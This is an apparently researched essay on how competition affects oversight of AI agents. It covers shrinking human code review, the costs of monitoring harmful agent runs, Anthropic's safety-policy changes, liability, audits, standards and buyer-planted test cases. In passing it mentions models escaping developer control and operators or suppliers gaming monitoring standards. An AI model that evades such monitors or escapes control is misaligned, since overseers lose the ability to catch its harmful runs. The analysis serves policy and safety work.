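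| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Human review more than doubled in total, but nine times as many changes were made without it. Total oversight can rise while oversight per change falls, just as total computation can rise while computation per task falls.

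He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may have done little good. But these measures miss serious incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, and the share of changes undone can fall simply because a company merges more of them.

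This company put no limit on AI spending, so it was not selecting for economy. Its spending on tokens for Claude Code, its main coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. Fifteen minutes of a reviewer's time might cost as much, so skipping a review could save as much money as the pull request's tokens cost. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after He and colleagues controlled for size and author.

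*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same shortage of reviewers across many organisations and warns that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Some firms have stopped trying to keep up with reviewing. The software company StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that humans must not review the code. Other firms insist that a person remain accountable at every step.

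A budget can cause this squeeze by itself if the operator sets it as a share of spending on agents. Suppose oversight gets 10%, which gives reviewers five minutes per alarm. A new agent then halves the cost of a task, and the company triples its number of runs. Spending on agents and the oversight budget both rise by half, but the number of alarms triples, so reviewers have only two and a half minutes for each. The budget should therefore follow the number of runs and the false-alarm rate. He and colleagues also advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes may be merged unread, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

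### Does competition remove oversight?

An operator pays for all of its monitoring but may receive only part of the benefit. Suppose each harmful run in the example would do $5,000 of damage if it weren't caught. Catching 90 a day then prevents $450,000 of damage. If the operator would have paid for only a tenth of that damage, monitoring saves it $45,000 a day. The cheap check alone costs $50,500 a day, so an operator that counts only its own losses does better without it. A rival that drops the check can also charge about 5 cents less per run.

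Combining two checks costs $6,550 a day and is worthwhile even if the operator bears only 1.5% of the damage, compared with 11% for the cheap check alone. In this example, competition removes only inefficient oversight.

Accidents may also come too late to affect which companies survive. Suppose a company that drops its oversight has a 3% chance each year of a ruinous accident. After five years, 86% of such companies will have had none. They will look better run than rivals that kept their oversight, and may have taken many of those rivals' customers.

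Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 for similar reasons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy listed levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models' capabilities got ahead of its protections. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. In the second, all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Firstpost's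 *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest protections at all. It also said its existing protections against weapons misuse, including the classifiers, had come at "reasonable costs". The new policy keeps these protections, which were becoming cheaper, but drops a promise that could have made Anthropic lose its position in the market.

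However, dropping its promise to hold back evidently did not stop Anthropic from doing so. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a new passage saying that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause in release is narrower than a pause in development, but it still gives competitors an opening. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps. Rules that also bound its rivals would reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking such steps.

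Failures can also cost a company enough to justify spending money on oversight. An accident may bring lawsuits, lost customers and weeks of work for engineers. The company would also find it harder to convince customers that it had fixed the fault if it lacked transcripts like those that helped investigators after the Hugging Face attack.

Companies also copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but such copying would spread oversight just as it spreads other useful techniques.

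The evidence is consistent with the view that competition reduces oversight that takes a lot of time or labour, such as human review and long pauses, more than automated oversight that takes little of either. But the evidence comes mainly from one software company and one AI developer, and neither case shows what would have happened with less competition.

### Changing what competition rewards

Liability makes an operator count more of the damage as its own cost. In the example, raising the operator's share of the damage from 10% to 20% would increase the benefit of monitoring from $45,000 to $90,000 a day, so the cheap check would be worth its $50,500 cost even on its own. Selection among operators would then favour those that monitor.

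Liability works less well for very large losses. A company worth $5 million can't pay for $100 million of damage, so it bears at most 5% of the loss even if it is fully liable. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less to companies with good monitoring. Victims also have to prove what happened. If a company can avoid paying by keeping no records, liability will favour companies that do so, so it needs to come with a duty to keep records.

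Some American law now provides for **required audits** of AI developers. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit duty begins a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that Illinois, New York and California have together created something close to a national standard, because developers offer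 the same models everywhere.

The cost of an audit should do little to distort competition. Even at $5 million, it would be less than 1% of revenue for any company large enough to need one. The audit's criteria matter more. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will test whether a company complies with its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that promises ten safeguards and provides nine could therefore fail, while one that promises three and provides all three passes. Such audits may favour companies that keep their word, but also companies that promise little. Publishing the frameworks reduces the advantage of promising little, because customers and journalists can compare them.

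The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties or major property damage from weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. It would not cover ordinary, expensive mistakes by a company's invoice agents.

**Minimum standards** remove the advantage of spending less on oversight. A company that adds 5 cents of monitoring to a 40-cent task raises its costs by an eighth and may lose customers. If every company has to add it, nobody gains by leaving it out, except perhaps sellers in places where the standard doesn't apply. Similarly, according to Anthropic's policy, the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers, and for countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

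A standard can still select for the wrong thing. If it requires a person to review every flagged run, an operator can save money by flagging fewer runs. If it instead requires monitors to catch 90% of the harmful runs that an examiner has planted, operators will compete to reach 90% at the lowest cost. Pressure to cut costs would then lead to better monitors, as it did when Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers use by more than 90%. The standard should also limit false alarms, or an operator could pass by flagging every run and leaving its reviewers to sort through them.

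**Buyers' own tests** can have a similar effect without a law. A buyer can plant 100 harmful test cases, involving no real payments or customers, among the tasks it sends to a supplier's agent. A monitor that catches 90% of such cases on average will usually catch between 84 and 96 of them. One that catches 70% on average would catch 84 or more only about once in 1,000 tests. The buyer can then pay more to suppliers that pass, so that the quality of oversight affects purchasing decisions, where cheap agents already have an advantage. Buyers can use the same method to test human reviewers, who may otherwise approve one false alarm after another without reading them.

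If the test cases cost $50 each to prepare, the whole test costs $5,000. For a buyer with 1,000 runs a day, that comes to 1.4 cents a run over a year. Small buyers could share the cost by using the same cases, as long as they keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise suppliers will tune their monitors to the test, and the market will select monitors for passing it.
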